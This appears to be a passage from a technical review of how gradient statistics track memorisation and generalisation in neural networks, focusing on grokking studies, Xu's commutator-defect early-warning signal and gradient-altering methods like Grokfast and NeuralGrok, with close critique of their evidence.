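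An example left out of training is effectively a test example. Averaged over the training set and over random choices of training data, the score therefore equals training accuracy minus test accuracy, the gap that grokking studies use, apart from the small effect of training on one example fewer. With ten equally likely random labels and a perfect training fit, the average is 0.9. In Manir and Rupa's addition run, it would have been about 0.8 while test accuracy stayed at 19.9%, and below 0.01 once test accuracy passed 99%.

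An average memorisation score of 0.5 could mean that every example has a score of 0.5, or that half the examples have been memorised completely and the other half not at all. Neither an accuracy gap nor a single gradient statistic for the whole network can distinguish these cases.

Estimating the probabilities is still difficult because a researcher would have to retrain the model several times without each example, which takes a lot of computation.

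*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs much less computation, called Cumulative Sample Gradient (CSG). Unlike the other measures, CSG uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights. For an image, this gradient measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. CSG accumulates it for each example over the course of training.

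An image's pixels usually affect only that image's loss, so the calculation that produces a batch's weight gradient can also provide a separate input gradient for each image with very little extra work. The images' weight gradients are normally added together during this calculation, and keeping them separate takes more memory and computation.

CSG relies on the observation that networks tend to learn less memorised examples earlier. If, as a simplification, each example added 1 to its total in every epoch until the network learned it, and nothing afterwards, an example learned at epoch 5 would have a total of 5, and one learned at epoch 50 a total of 50. Ravikumar and colleagues prove bounds that connect CSG to memorisation and to learning time.

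In the reported experiments, CSG correlated highly with Feldman and Zhang's score and took up to 100,000 times less computation. It was also about 140 times faster than an earlier substitute based on how sharply the loss curves around each input, and about 10 times faster than one that adds up each example's loss. CSG reportedly gave the best results so far at finding mislabelled examples, which requires only a good ranking. The high correlation doesn't establish a CSG value above which an example counts as memorised.

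CSG is also not an obvious tool for dating a phase change. In Manir and Rupa's run, the network had fitted all 1,882 pairs by step 1,000, so every pair has an early learning time, which stayed fixed for the rest of the run. The pairs' average memorisation score, however, would have been about 0.8 at step 1,000 and close to zero 32,000 steps later. CSG might still change in a useful way during such a run, but not because of its link to learning time.

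Part of the saving comes from ending training early. Ravikumar and colleagues noticed that input gradients rise, peak and decline, and that the size of the weights follows the same timing, so they stop when the weights are largest, which requires no validation set. In a grokking run, though, weight decay often shrinks the weights between memorisation and generalisation, so this rule could stop the run just before the network generalises. Golechha's run with steadily growing weights might have had no peak to stop at.

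### Runs without a single switching point

Under Feldman's definition, a network can memorise some examples while it learns a general rule from others. Chatterjee and Zielinski observed this when they gave half of the ImageNet training images random labels. As a group, the correctly labelled images had higher coherence than the mislabelled ones, and ResNet-50 learned them much faster. Some mislabelled images may also have had gradients in common, which could have taught the network errors that carried over to the test images.

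Clean data can be just as uneven. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50 eight times, stopping each run at 50% training accuracy. About 252,000 images were classified correctly in all eight runs, and about 249,000 were classified incorrectly in all of them. They then built one dataset of mostly easy images and another of mostly hard ones. The easy set had higher coherence and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. A network trained on the hard set classified only 17% of easy test images correctly, compared with 71% for one trained on the easy set.

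An image doesn't seem to be easy or hard on its own. When trained on a single image, AlexNet needed an average of 41 steps for a hard image and 43 for an easy one, which is not a significant difference. Easy images become easy because a step on one of them helps many others.

This creates a problem for any gradient measure averaged over a whole training set. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 examples follow the same rule and have identical gradients, while the other 100 have wrong labels and gradients at right angles to every other gradient. If all the gradients have the same length, mα starts at about 810. Once the network has learned the rule, the 900 gradients vanish and only the mislabelled examples still contribute, so mα falls to 1 even though the network still applies the rule correctly to new examples.

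The sharp fall in coherence marks a change in which examples supply the gradient. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* describes the same effect in trained networks, where a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the gradient once the network classifies the ordinary ones correctly. A run like this has no single moment at which the network switches between memorising and generalising. Plotting coherence separately for groups of examples would be more informative. That is easy when the researcher has randomised the labels and knows which ones are wrong, but much harder with ordinary data.

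Small arithmetic tasks may be unusual in that most examples could plausibly go from memorised to generalised at about the same time, since one rule covers every entry in an addition table. A diagnostic that shows a clear switch on these tasks may show none on photographs or text.

### Fluid simulators with low test error

Gradients can also disagree when test error is low. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that simulate fluids. Each network receives the state of a two-dimensional flow on a 128 × 128 grid and predicts the state one time step later. To simulate a longer period, it uses its own predictions as inputs.

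The main dataset had 6,500 simulated flows for each of three classes of starting condition. Amarel and colleagues trained two common kinds of image network, a UNet with about 13 million parameters and a vision transformer with about 5 million, three times each. They then examined how a small training step on one state would affect the error on another, using flows that the networks had not trained on. This is similar to stiffness, except that they adjust the step to limit how much it changes the network's outputs.

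The same physical equations apply at every time and to every starting condition. Amarel and colleagues argue that if a network had learned those equations, a step that improved its prediction at one time should also affect its predictions at other times. Instead, the effect was strong for nearby times but faded quickly as the time difference grew. Steps on flows from one class of starting condition had almost no effect on predictions for flows from another. Amarel and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of fluid simulations.

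Amarel and colleagues conclude that the networks interpolate between similar training states and have not learned one shared physical law. The networks still generalise in the usual sense, because they made accurate one-step predictions for new flows from the same three classes. But the conclusion gives reason to doubt that what they learned would carry over to other times and starting conditions, which matters to anyone who wants to use such a simulator outside its training data.

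The evidence for that broader conclusion is less direct than it looks, because gradients depend on the errors that remain. A network could have learned most of the shared law and still have small errors specific to each time. Coherence on real ImageNet photographs also fell to about 1 by the end of training, even though the network had generalised. Amarel and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting that the pattern was present throughout training.

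Their adjustment to the training step could also hide agreement. If two outputs' sensitivities to the weights have a cosine of 0.9, an ordinary step on one would strongly affect the other. But if the network has enough parameters to change the two outputs independently, the fully adjusted step changes only the intended output, and the measured effect on the other is zero. The simulators had more parameters than the roughly 3.1 million output values in a batch, so this could happen on a large scale. Adding a regularisation term to the adjustment preserves some of the overlap, but the result then depends on the size of that term. Measuring plain cosine stiffness on the same flows would be a useful check.

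A more direct test would be to train a simulator on two classes of starting condition and measure its error on the third. A high error would support Amarel and colleagues' interpretation without relying on gradients. A low error would mean the simulator had transferred what it learned even though the gradients seemed unrelated.

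## Studies that use gradients to predict generalisation in advance

A useful signal of future generalisation has to appear before test accuracy rises, and it should not appear in runs where test accuracy never rises. The most detailed attempt to find such a signal in gradients uses the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of training on two batches depends on their order. Yongzhong Xu tested it in three studies in 2026, first on modular arithmetic and then on other tasks.

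### Two batches in two orders

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, calculates the defect from two random training batches, A and B:

1. From the current parameters θ, take a small step on A. Calculate B's gradient at the new position and take a step on B. Call the result θ_AB.
2. Go back to θ and take the steps in the opposite order, B and then A. Call the result θ_BA.
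3. Divide the distance between the two results by the product of the lengths of the two first steps:

D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| × |ηg_B|)

Here g_A and g_B are the two batches' gradients at θ, and η is a step size of 0.001, regardless of the learning rate used in training. The steps change only copies of the network, so they don't affect training.

If the gradients were the same everywhere near θ, the order could not matter, because each batch would produce the same step whenever its turn came. The order matters because a step on A changes B's gradient, and a step on B changes A's. Curvature describes how fast a gradient changes as the parameters move. If the matrices H_A and H_B contain the curvature of the two batches' losses, B's gradient after a step on A is about g_B − ηH_B g_A. Using this and the matching expression for A gives

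θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The ordinary steps cancel, and only the terms with curvature remain.

For example, suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and that A's loss is ½(θ − 1)² and B's is ½(θ + 1)², so both have a curvature of 1. Starting from θ = 3 with η = 0.1, a step on A takes θ to 2.8, and a step on B then takes it to 2.42. In the opposite order, θ goes to 2.6 and then 2.44. The results differ by 0.02 and the first steps have lengths 0.2 and 0.4, so D = 0.02/(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.25.

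D depends on more than curvature, though. Two identical batches give a D of zero however curved the loss is. D also rises when the gradients shrink and the curvature stays the same, because it divides by two gradient lengths while each term in the numerator contains only one gradient. Moving the example's best values to 0.1 and −0.1 and its starting point to 0.3 keeps the curvature at 1 but makes the gradients ten times smaller, which raises D from 0.25 to 2.5.

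Gradients usually shrink as a network fits its training set, so fitting alone could produce part of any rise in D. With cross-entropy loss, the curvature usually falls too, which would limit this effect. Plotting the gradient lengths beside D would show how much they contribute.

The measurement requires no test data. It takes four forward-backward passes, each of which calculates a loss and its gradient, because each of the two batches needs a gradient at two positions. Xu used the median of nine measurements in the arithmetic study and the median of five in the next one. If the batches are as large as those in training, the 20 passes for five measurements add about 20% to the computation when repeated every 100 steps, and 4% when repeated every 500.

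### When the signal fires

The onset is the first step at which the median defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline. The baseline is the median of the first three measurements in the run. The floor of 20 prevents noise from triggering the signal when the baseline is close to zero.

A run counts as having generalised if its test accuracy reaches 98% and stays there for three successive checks. The lead time is the number of steps from the onset to generalisation. In the arithmetic study, Xu used the 98% rule to decide which runs had generalised, but used the first step with 90% test accuracy to calculate lead times.

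### Modular arithmetic, commands and brackets

In the arithmetic study, Xu trained a two-layer transformer on half the table for each of six operations modulo 97. With a learning rate of 0.001 and strong weight decay, the network reached 90% test accuracy on addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps. It never generalised on a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. In all 12 successful runs (four operations from three random starts each), the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before 90% test accuracy, with an average lead of 1,117 steps.

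These 12 runs are the best evidence that the defect can give advance warning of generalisation. Its onset came at about step 1,600 on average, while Xu treats the network as having memorised its training set by step 500, so the onset did not simply reflect the network fitting its training data.

Xu also reports a sign test. If the onset were equally likely to come before or after generalisation, the probability of it coming first in all 12 runs would be 1 in 4,096. This hypothesis is too easy to reject, because grokking is delayed generalisation by definition. Anything that happens around the time the model fits the training data, such as training accuracy reaching 100%, would come first and pass the same test.

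A larger sweep of 108 runs covered six learning rates. The same four operations generalised at every rate, and the other two never did. At the lowest rate, 0.00003, generalisation took about 136,000 steps on average, and the onset came about 128,000 steps earlier. At a rate of 0.001, the lead fell to 43% of the time to generalisation, and at 0.003 it fell to 24%. Xu considers the onset simultaneous with generalisation, not predictive of it, at rates of 0.003 and above.

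Two further runs, with weaker weight decay and a third layer, took about 570,000 steps to generalise. The onset came before generalisation in both, but the reported leads are inconsistent. One table gives an average lead of about 558,000 steps and also a lead of 55% of the run, which would be about 314,000 steps. A plotted run has a lead of about 400,000 steps.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) then applied the same onset rule to two other tasks. In SCAN, the network translates short English commands into actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of 24 brackets and reports how many are open at each position, so "(()" gives 1, 2, 1. The rule's threshold was fixed in advance because it came from the earlier study.

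| | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 290,000 | about 1.5 million | about 150,000 |
| Training examples | about 4,700 | 2,048 | 50 |
| Runs in the sweep | 108 | 13 | 16 |
| Runs that generalised | 72 | 12 | 15 |
| Runs in the fitted law | 43 | 11 | 14 |
| Fitted exponent | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Lead at the slowest learning rate, as a share of the time to generalisation | 95% | 97% | 96% |

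(The 72 assumes that all three random starts succeeded wherever an operation generalised.)

The onset came between 800 and 112,000 steps before generalisation for SCAN, and between 200 and 65,000 steps before it for Dyck. One SCAN network generalised at step 2,500 without an onset. For Dyck, the table of individual runs lists an onset before generalisation in all 15 successful runs, but the text and the fitted law include only 14.

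The arithmetic sweep has many more misses. Xu fitted the law to every successful run with a detectable onset, which leaves out 29 of the 72, or about 40%. Many of these were probably at high learning rates, where the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60 and could easily fail the floor of 20. But the two highest rates account for at most 24 of the missing runs, so some must have been at lower rates. These misses also weaken Xu's description of the onset, at least as the rule defines it, as a necessary precondition for grokking.

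### The choice of generalisation step

The lead time depends on the test accuracy that counts as generalisation. In another part of the SCAN and Dyck study, Xu dates generalisation in six runs by the first step with 95% test accuracy. The average lead is then 800 steps for Dyck at a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 4,733 under the 98% rule, and 2,033 steps for SCAN at 0.0001, compared with 5,767. The onsets are the same under both rules, so most of each longer lead came after the network had first reached 95%.

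The two definitions differ even more in an unstable run. In the Dyck runs with the highest learning rate, test accuracy crossed 98% more than 80 times. One network first reached 98% at step 900, which was also its onset, but didn't hold it for three checks until step 11,900. Its lead is therefore zero if measured to the first crossing and 11,000 steps if measured to the point where accuracy held.

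In all three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001, the onset came at step 200, but the networks met the 98% rule at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The onset therefore didn't predict which network would take longest. With measurements every 100 steps, step 200 is among the three measurements that set the baseline, so the onset rule could hardly have fired earlier.

### A law for the lead time

Xu fitted the lead times to the formula

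lead = C × tᵅ

where t is the step at which the network generalised. An exponent α above 1 means that the lead grows faster than t. Xu concludes that the defect is most useful for slow runs, where waiting costs the most.

The exponent is clearly above 1 for SCAN, with a standard error of 0.04. For Dyck it is 1.13 with a standard error of 0.10, which is compatible with proportionality. Fitting the averages for each learning rate gives 1.08 for Dyck, and Xu's earlier analysis with only three learning rates gave 0.91.

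A more serious problem with the formula is that t appears on both sides, because the lead time is t minus the onset step. The two sides are therefore partly correlated by construction. Even a signal that fired at the same step in every run would also have a lead that grows more than proportionally with t. If the onset were always at step 1,000, a network that generalised at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000, and one that generalised at step 100,000 would have a lead of 99,000. Multiplying t by 50 would multiply the lead by 99, an exponent of 1.17.

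The SCAN runs show how much this matters. The numbers in the rest of this discussion of the law are calculated from Xu's published table and fitted curves, and Xu does not report them. Replacing every measured onset with step 1,000 and repeating the fit gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² (the share of variation that the curve accounts for) of 0.985, compared with 1.18 and 0.990 for the measured onsets. Since a fixed onset produces nearly the same law, the good fit is almost no evidence that the defect predicts when a network will generalise.

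The fitted curve also breaks down for long runs. For SCAN it is

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

Beyond about 39,000 steps, this gives a lead longer than the whole run, which would put the onset before training started. At 115,000 steps, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, while the observed lead was 112,000. The Dyck curve has the same problem beyond about 51,000 steps.

To use the law as a forecast, a researcher would have to work out t from the onset. On the SCAN curve, one onset can match two values of t. For example, an onset at step 1,500 corresponds to generalisation at about step 4,700 or about step 29,000. The latest onset on the curve is at about step 2,400, but the slowest SCAN run had its onset at step 3,000, so the curve gives no forecast for that run.

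The onset is a poor predictor of when an individual run will generalise. Three SCAN runs had an onset at step 1,000 and generalised at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. Those three runs had different learning rates, but two runs with the same learning rate and an onset at step 1,500 generalised at steps 4,000 and 16,000. In the Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.0001, the network with the earliest onset generalised last, and the one with the latest onset generalised first.

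On logarithmic scales, the onset's correlation with the generalisation step is 0.75 for SCAN and 0.68 for Dyck. But a lower learning rate tends to delay both, and the researcher knows the learning rate before training begins, so a useful forecast would have to improve on a guess based on the learning rate alone.

### Lead times with different weight decay

The SCAN and Dyck runs all used the same weight decay. In Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, varying it produced a much less regular pattern. Networks of about 300,000 parameters learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, and the averages over three random starts were as follows:

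| Weight decay | Onset step | Generalisation step | Lead | Lead as a share of the time to generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6,600 | 13,133 | 6,533 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 15,400 | 16,200 | 800 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 19,133 | 28,200 | 9,067 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 17,667 | 45,067 | 27,400 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 29,467 | 97,933 | 68,467 | 70% |

Reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.5 delayed generalisation slightly but shortened the lead by almost 90%. A law that predicts the lead from the generalisation step alone can't describe this. The pattern changed again on a third task, a² + b², where the lead at a weight decay of 0.5 was 77% of the time to generalisation.

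Xu reports that the onset came first in all 42 conditions. Fifteen of these are two-task runs. The other 27 come from nine three-task networks, each counted once per task even though it has only one defect curve. The reported probability of about 1 in 130 million for the three-task result assumes that the 27 are independent. The same test on nine networks gives 1 in 512, which is still small but has the same weakness as the sign test for arithmetic.

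In the two-task runs with a weight decay of 0.3 or less, the defect repeatedly jumped to between 100 and 5,000 times its baseline and then fell back. Its rolling median stayed flat until just before generalisation. The onset rule fires at the first jump, so the longest lead times may depend on brief spikes. In one three-task run, the defect spiked at step 3,700, but test accuracy on addition did not reach 90% until step 162,900.

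For practical monitoring, Xu recommends waiting for a sustained rise. That would probably make the alarm more reliable, but the flat rolling median suggests it would also shorten the warning considerably. The published lead times therefore don't show how much warning this procedure would give.

### Base rates

Of the 29 SCAN and Dyck runs in the sweeps, 27 generalised, so always predicting generalisation would be right 93% of the time without any measurement.

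At best, the onset rule is slightly more accurate than always predicting success, which would be right in 27 of the 29 runs, or 93%. The rule fired in 26 of the 27 successful runs, but the tables of individual runs don't cover the two that failed. If it fired in neither, treating an onset as a prediction of success would be right in 28 of 29 runs, or 97%. If it fired in both, the figure would be 90%. Either way, two failures are too few to test a forecast.

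All 36 failures in the arithmetic sweep come from the same two operations, and the operation alone was enough to predict the outcome at every learning rate. The defect would be more useful if it could predict which runs generalise when the same task and settings produce different outcomes, as in Manir and Rupa's addition runs.

Xu makes a smaller forecast that has the same problem. In two of three random starts, networks learning addition and multiplication together first learned the task whose loss curved downwards more steeply midway through training. Multiplication came first in all three, so always choosing multiplication would have done better.

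Wang and colleagues also evaluated their output-probability measure on 18 runs, a fairer test because 13 of them did not grok. The measure reached an AUROC of about 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen run that grokked scored higher than a randomly chosen run that did not about 92% of the time. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't improve just because most runs succeed. It is calculated without choosing a threshold, which an actual alarm would still need.

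### The claim of no false positives

Xu reports "no false positives" in six SCAN and Dyck control runs without weight decay, on the basis that none of them generalised. But a false positive is a run in which the signal fires and generalisation doesn't follow, so the claim should be based on how many of the six controls had a signal onset. Their failure to generalise doesn't show that none did.

The arithmetic study suggests that such false alarms are common. On the two operations that the network never learned, the defect rose to about 30 to 50 times its baseline, well above the tenfold rise that the onset rule requires. The rule also sets a floor of 20. Xu gives the peaks only as multiples of the baseline, so whether these runs passed the floor depends on their baselines. The run with the highest peak, 47 times its baseline, would pass if that baseline was above about 0.43.

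Xu interprets these controls as having had an onset, and calls the onset "necessary but not sufficient" for grokking. If all six control runs at the standard learning rate crossed the threshold, then all 18 runs with strong weight decay had an onset. Twelve of those 18 generalised, so an onset would have meant a 67% chance of generalising, the same as the overall rate for those runs.

Xu reports that without weight decay, the four learnable operations show a comparable acceleration in the defect but do not generalise. The two-task networks trained without weight decay also never generalised, and their final defect ranged from 0 to 52. At least one therefore ended well above the floor of 20, and would count as a false positive if its baseline was below about 5.

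In the arithmetic runs with strong weight decay, a higher threshold of 100 times baseline would have excluded all the controls and still detected every successful network, since these all eventually reached at least 513 times their baselines. But Xu points out that the two groups' curves overlap early in training, so they can be separated only in hindsight. A higher threshold would also be crossed later, perhaps leaving little warning, and it would have to work at high learning rates, where the defect rises much less.

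Some of the failures may also be partial successes. Xu reports that no failed operation exceeded 78% test accuracy, which suggests that at least one came close to that figure, far above chance. An onset in such a run could reflect something real about what the network was learning, though it would still be a false alarm for anyone expecting 98% accuracy.

In the arithmetic study, Xu accepts most of this and concludes that the defect's value lies in detecting a change in the loss landscape, "not in predicting whether grokking will occur". The SCAN and Dyck study, however, recommends the defect for monitoring and states that generalisation is likely to follow a spike within a predictable window. The evidence fits the arithmetic study's more cautious conclusion better.

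### The direction of the defect

Xu's best argument that the spike is specific to grokking is based on the direction of the difference θ_AB − θ_BA, a vector with one entry per parameter. Xu measures how much of this vector lies along a few directions that the network has used for learning, such as the main directions of its weights or of the change in its weights since training began. Xu then divides this by the result for the same number of random directions, so a ratio of 1 means no special alignment.

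In Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001, this ratio stayed near 1 while the network memorised its training set and rose to between 2 and 3 shortly before generalisation. In networks without weight decay, the ratio stayed near 1 throughout. Xu therefore argues that the spike before grokking is structured, unlike the moderate growth in curvature that also occurs in runs that fail.

The ratio could become a better diagnostic, but it cannot yet forecast generalisation. Xu compared phases of training using labels such as "pre-grok", which can be assigned only after the network has generalised, and set no threshold for the ratio. The controls also differ from the successful runs in weight decay, which by itself concentrates the weights into fewer directions, so the ratio might reflect weight decay rather than approaching generalisation.

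The arithmetic study has better controls because the two operations that failed had the same weight decay as the others. In the failed runs, less than half of the defect lay along the main directions of the weights. In successful runs, this share was 0.3 to 0.5 during memorisation and rose above 0.9 only after generalisation. The two groups therefore looked similar during memorisation, when a forecast would have been useful.

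The timing also differs between tasks. In arithmetic, Xu describes the ratio as above 1 during memorisation and below 1 after generalisation, whereas in Dyck it rises late. Elsewhere in the same study, Xu reports a ratio of 50 to 200 throughout training for the weights' main directions, which is hard to reconcile with a fall below 1.

An earlier version of the argument uses the directions in which the weights moved most during training. Xu found that the defect was almost exactly perpendicular to these directions in every condition. Chance would produce the same result, because there were at most 24 such directions among 290,000 parameters. Xu recognises this and compares them with random directions, but the perpendicularity is the same in runs that succeed and runs that fail, so it can't help predict which runs will succeed.

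### Other forecasts from gradients and weight updates

All the evidence on the commutator defect as a warning of grokking comes from Xu, and no one seems to have independently replicated it yet. Xu also ran experiments that suppress or amplify parts of the gradient, but those address what causes grokking more than how to predict it.

A second measure in the same studies has better controls. Xu takes the ten most recent changes in the attention weights (those that control how a transformer combines its inputs) and finds the main directions among them. The measure is σ₂² − σ₃², where σ₂ and σ₃ are the sizes of the movement along the second and third largest directions. It fell before generalisation in all 12 successful arithmetic runs, by a factor of 40 on average. It fell in only one of 12 matched runs without weight decay, and that network eventually grokked, at step 41,700. Xu also reports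 no fall for the two operations that failed to generalise despite weight decay.

This separates successes from failures much more clearly than the defect's onset does. But the reported fall is measured from the highest value before generalisation to the value at the generalisation step, and a failed run has no such step. A forecast made during training would need a rule that doesn't rely on knowing that step. The measure also depends on the size of the weight changes. If they all became 6.3 times smaller, it would fall by a factor of 40 even if their directions stayed the same.

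A related ratio, which avoids the problem of size, measures how sharply the leading directions of the weight changes stand out from the next one. In the arithmetic runs, it averaged 1.40 before generalisation in successful networks and 2.83 in networks trained without weight decay. It was about 3.4 for the two operations that failed to generalise even with weight decay. This is promising because the groups differ before generalisation and the difference isn't only due to weight decay.

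But the values don't carry over to other settings. For networks learning three tasks, the averages were 1.41 and 1.77, with enough spread that the two groups probably overlap. Xu reports values of about 2 to 6 for SCAN and Dyck, so a cut-off chosen on arithmetic would classify successful networks as failures. Part of the difference may come from using only three or five weight changes in these two tasks instead of ten.

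A much cheaper signal is a running average of the gradient. *ILDR* (2026) takes it from GrokFast, the method for speeding up grokking that Zhou and colleagues also tested, but leaves training unchanged and only records the average:

average at step t = 0.99 × previous average + 0.01 × current gradient

During memorisation, the gradients at different steps tend to cancel out, so their average stays small. According to *ILDR*, this average grows when generalisation begins and the gradients start to point in a more consistent direction, then shrinks as training converges. The calculation uses gradients that training already produces, so it adds almost no computation.

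This measures gradient agreement over time instead of across examples, but the average also grows if the gradients become longer. Dividing the average's length by the typical length of a single gradient would remove much of this ambiguity. The ratio would be about 0.07 for gradients of equal length in unrelated directions and 1 for gradients that always point the same way.

*ILDR* uses this signal as a baseline for its own forecast, which is based on the network's internal representations. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes 2023 work by Notsawo and colleagues that predicts grokking from the training loss alone, using its frequency pattern early in a run. The training log already contains this loss, so a gradient-based warning would need to predict grokking better to justify any extra computation.

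## Experiments that alter the gradients

Recording a gradient measure during training can show that the measure changes when a network generalises, but not that the change affects generalisation. Altering the gradients tests this more directly. If researchers amplify or remove one part of the gradient and the network generalises at a different time, either that part or a side effect of the alteration influences generalisation.

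Even a clean result of this kind would not make that part a useful diagnostic. Weight decay, for example, strongly affected when Xu's two-task networks generalised, but its value stays the same throughout a run, so a researcher can't use it to tell whether the network has generalised yet.

### Amplifying the slow part of the gradient

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, suggested that the fast-changing part of the gradient causes memorisation and the slow-changing part causes generalisation. Their method, Grokfast, amplifies the slow part. In the best settings for its first version, Grokfast-MA, each step works as follows:

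1. Calculate the current gradient as usual.
2. Average it with the gradients from the previous 99 steps.
3. Multiply this average by 5 and add it to the current gradient.
4. Pass the result to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

Suppose one gradient entry alternates between 1.1 and −0.9, which combines a steady part of 0.1 with a part that flips between 1 and −1. The flipping part averages to zero over 100 steps, so Grokfast adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the entry now alternates between 1.6 and −0.4. This makes the steady part six times larger and leaves the flipping part unchanged.

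Storing 100 gradients takes a lot of memory. A second version, Grokfast-EMA, stores only a running average. At each step, the new average is 0.98 times the old average plus 0.02 times the current gradient.

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97. Ordinary training took 39,890 steps to reach 95% test accuracy, and Grokfast-MA took 2,940, which is 13.6 times fewer. Their best-known result, a speed-up of more than 50 times, also required a weight decay of 0.01. The same weight decay without Grokfast made training unstable, so the 50-fold speed-up depends on using both. Each step also took 2.4 times as long, so the speed-up in time was about 20-fold.

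Lee and colleagues tested the idea behind Grokfast with two variations. When they switched it on only after step 500, once the network had fitted its training set, the network generalised even sooner, at step 1,920. This fits their view that the slow part of the gradient matters most after memorisation. But when they used only the slow part after step 500, training did not converge, so the division into a fast part that memorises and a slow part that generalises is too simple.

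Grokfast also leads to a different solution. The ordinary network ended about 16 times as far from its initial weights as the Grokfast network did. A gradient-measure threshold that works on ordinary runs might therefore fail on Grokfast runs, even though both networks generalise.

On handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues report a 22-fold reduction in the delay. They made the steady part of the gradient only 1.1 times larger and used a weight decay of 2.0. Such a small amplification seems unlikely to have caused most of the reduction, so the result is weak evidence of Grokfast's effect unless the baseline had the same weight decay.

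### Grokfast under other settings

The large speed-ups seem reproducible. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, reran Grokfast with the original code and settings. The number of steps fell from 55,780 to 910 on multiplication, and by a factor of 24 on handwritten digits.

The effects were much smaller in other settings. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained transformers on addition modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1.0. Grokfast only reduced the median time to generalise from 19,950 epochs to 16,150.

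In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) tried five Grokfast strengths on a simpler network with a weight decay of 0.1. The best one took 372,000 steps on average, compared with 362,000 for ordinary training, although it succeeded in all five runs while ordinary training succeeded in only four. Raising weight decay to 1.0 without Grokfast reduced the average to 27,000 steps.

The difference has a few possible explanations. Howe's baseline already had strong weight decay, so Grokfast may have had less delay to remove. Kazanskii's running average kept 99.9% of its old value at each step, above the 80% to 99% that Lee and colleagues recommend. Howe and Kazanskii also trained on the whole training set at every step. This removes the random differences between batches, so Grokfast had less noise to average out.

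### A learned transformation

Zhou and colleagues introduced NeuralGrok, a method that learns which gradient entries to amplify. It sets aside 2% of the training examples, or about 94 sums for addition modulo 97, and trains the main network on the rest. A small second network gives each gradient entry a weight, and the weights add up to 1. NeuralGrok multiplies each entry by its weight, rescales the gradient to length 1, and uses the result to update the main network.

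Every four steps, NeuralGrok takes a trial step on a copy of the main network and measures the loss on the examples it set aside. It then adjusts the second network to make this loss lower. The table gives the number of steps to 95% test accuracy:

| Task | Standard training | Grokfast-MA | Grokfast-EMA | NeuralGrok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b mod 97 | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 | 900 |
| a − b mod 97 | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 | 1,467 |
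| a × b mod 97 | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 | 918 |
| a² − b mod 97 | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 | 1,845 |
| ac + bd − e mod 7 | not reached | 8,853 | not reached | 1,896 |

NeuralGrok was fastest on every task except subtraction. These are counts of steps, though, and NeuralGrok's steps require extra computation.

NeuralGrok's second network learns from a direct test of generalisation on examples set aside from ordinary training, so its success doesn't show that the training gradients alone contain enough information to detect generalisation. A researcher who has these examples could detect it by watching the main network's accuracy on them.

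Part of the benefit comes from rescaling. Zhou and colleagues ran standard training without the second network, rescaling every gradient to a fixed length. On addition, lengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 all made training much more stable, and 0.5 gave the fastest generalisation. A length of 0.01 made learning very slow. With a length of 1, standard training also learned the five-number task, which it had failed without rescaling. The table of step counts omits this control, so it is unclear how much the learned weights add.

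The learned transformation transferred poorly between tasks. When Zhou and colleagues trained the second network on other tasks and then used it for subtraction, generalisation still clearly lagged behind memorisation. They suggest that the network had adapted to patterns specific to each task. A simpler reason may also be that, in their code, the second network receives only the value of each gradient entry, not which parameter it belongs to. It can learn to favour entries of a certain size, but that size may well differ between tasks. Either way, the experiment did not find a part of the gradient that drives generalisation across tasks.

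### Equal speed in every direction

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's own method, egalitarian gradient descent, is based on the idea that some directions of learning are much slower than others. A layer's gradient is a matrix G, which can be written as

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a separate direction of change, and its singular value s sets how fast the layer moves in that direction. If s₁ is 3 and s₂ is 0.01, the layer moves 300 times as fast in the first direction as in the second. Egalitarian gradient descent replaces every nonzero singular value with 1. Muon, an optimiser that some developers use for large language models, does something similar.

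Their theory uses a linear model with one strong and one weak feature. The strong feature is enough to fit the training examples, but the model gets the test examples wrong until it has also corrected its weight on the weak one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error in a direction of strength 1 halves about every 7 steps, while the error in a direction of strength 0.01 halves about every 690. Equalising the two speeds removes the delay between fitting the training examples and getting the test examples right.

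On addition modulo 97, the method reduced the time to 95% accuracy from 5,392 epochs to 116 in a two-layer network. A simpler version, which only rescales each column of the gradient matrix to the same length, took 328 epochs but slightly less time overall because each epoch was faster. Rescaling alone therefore gave much of the benefit here, although it failed completely on one of the other tasks. On multiplication with a transformer, Grokfast took 910 steps, compared with 1,170 for the exact egalitarian method.

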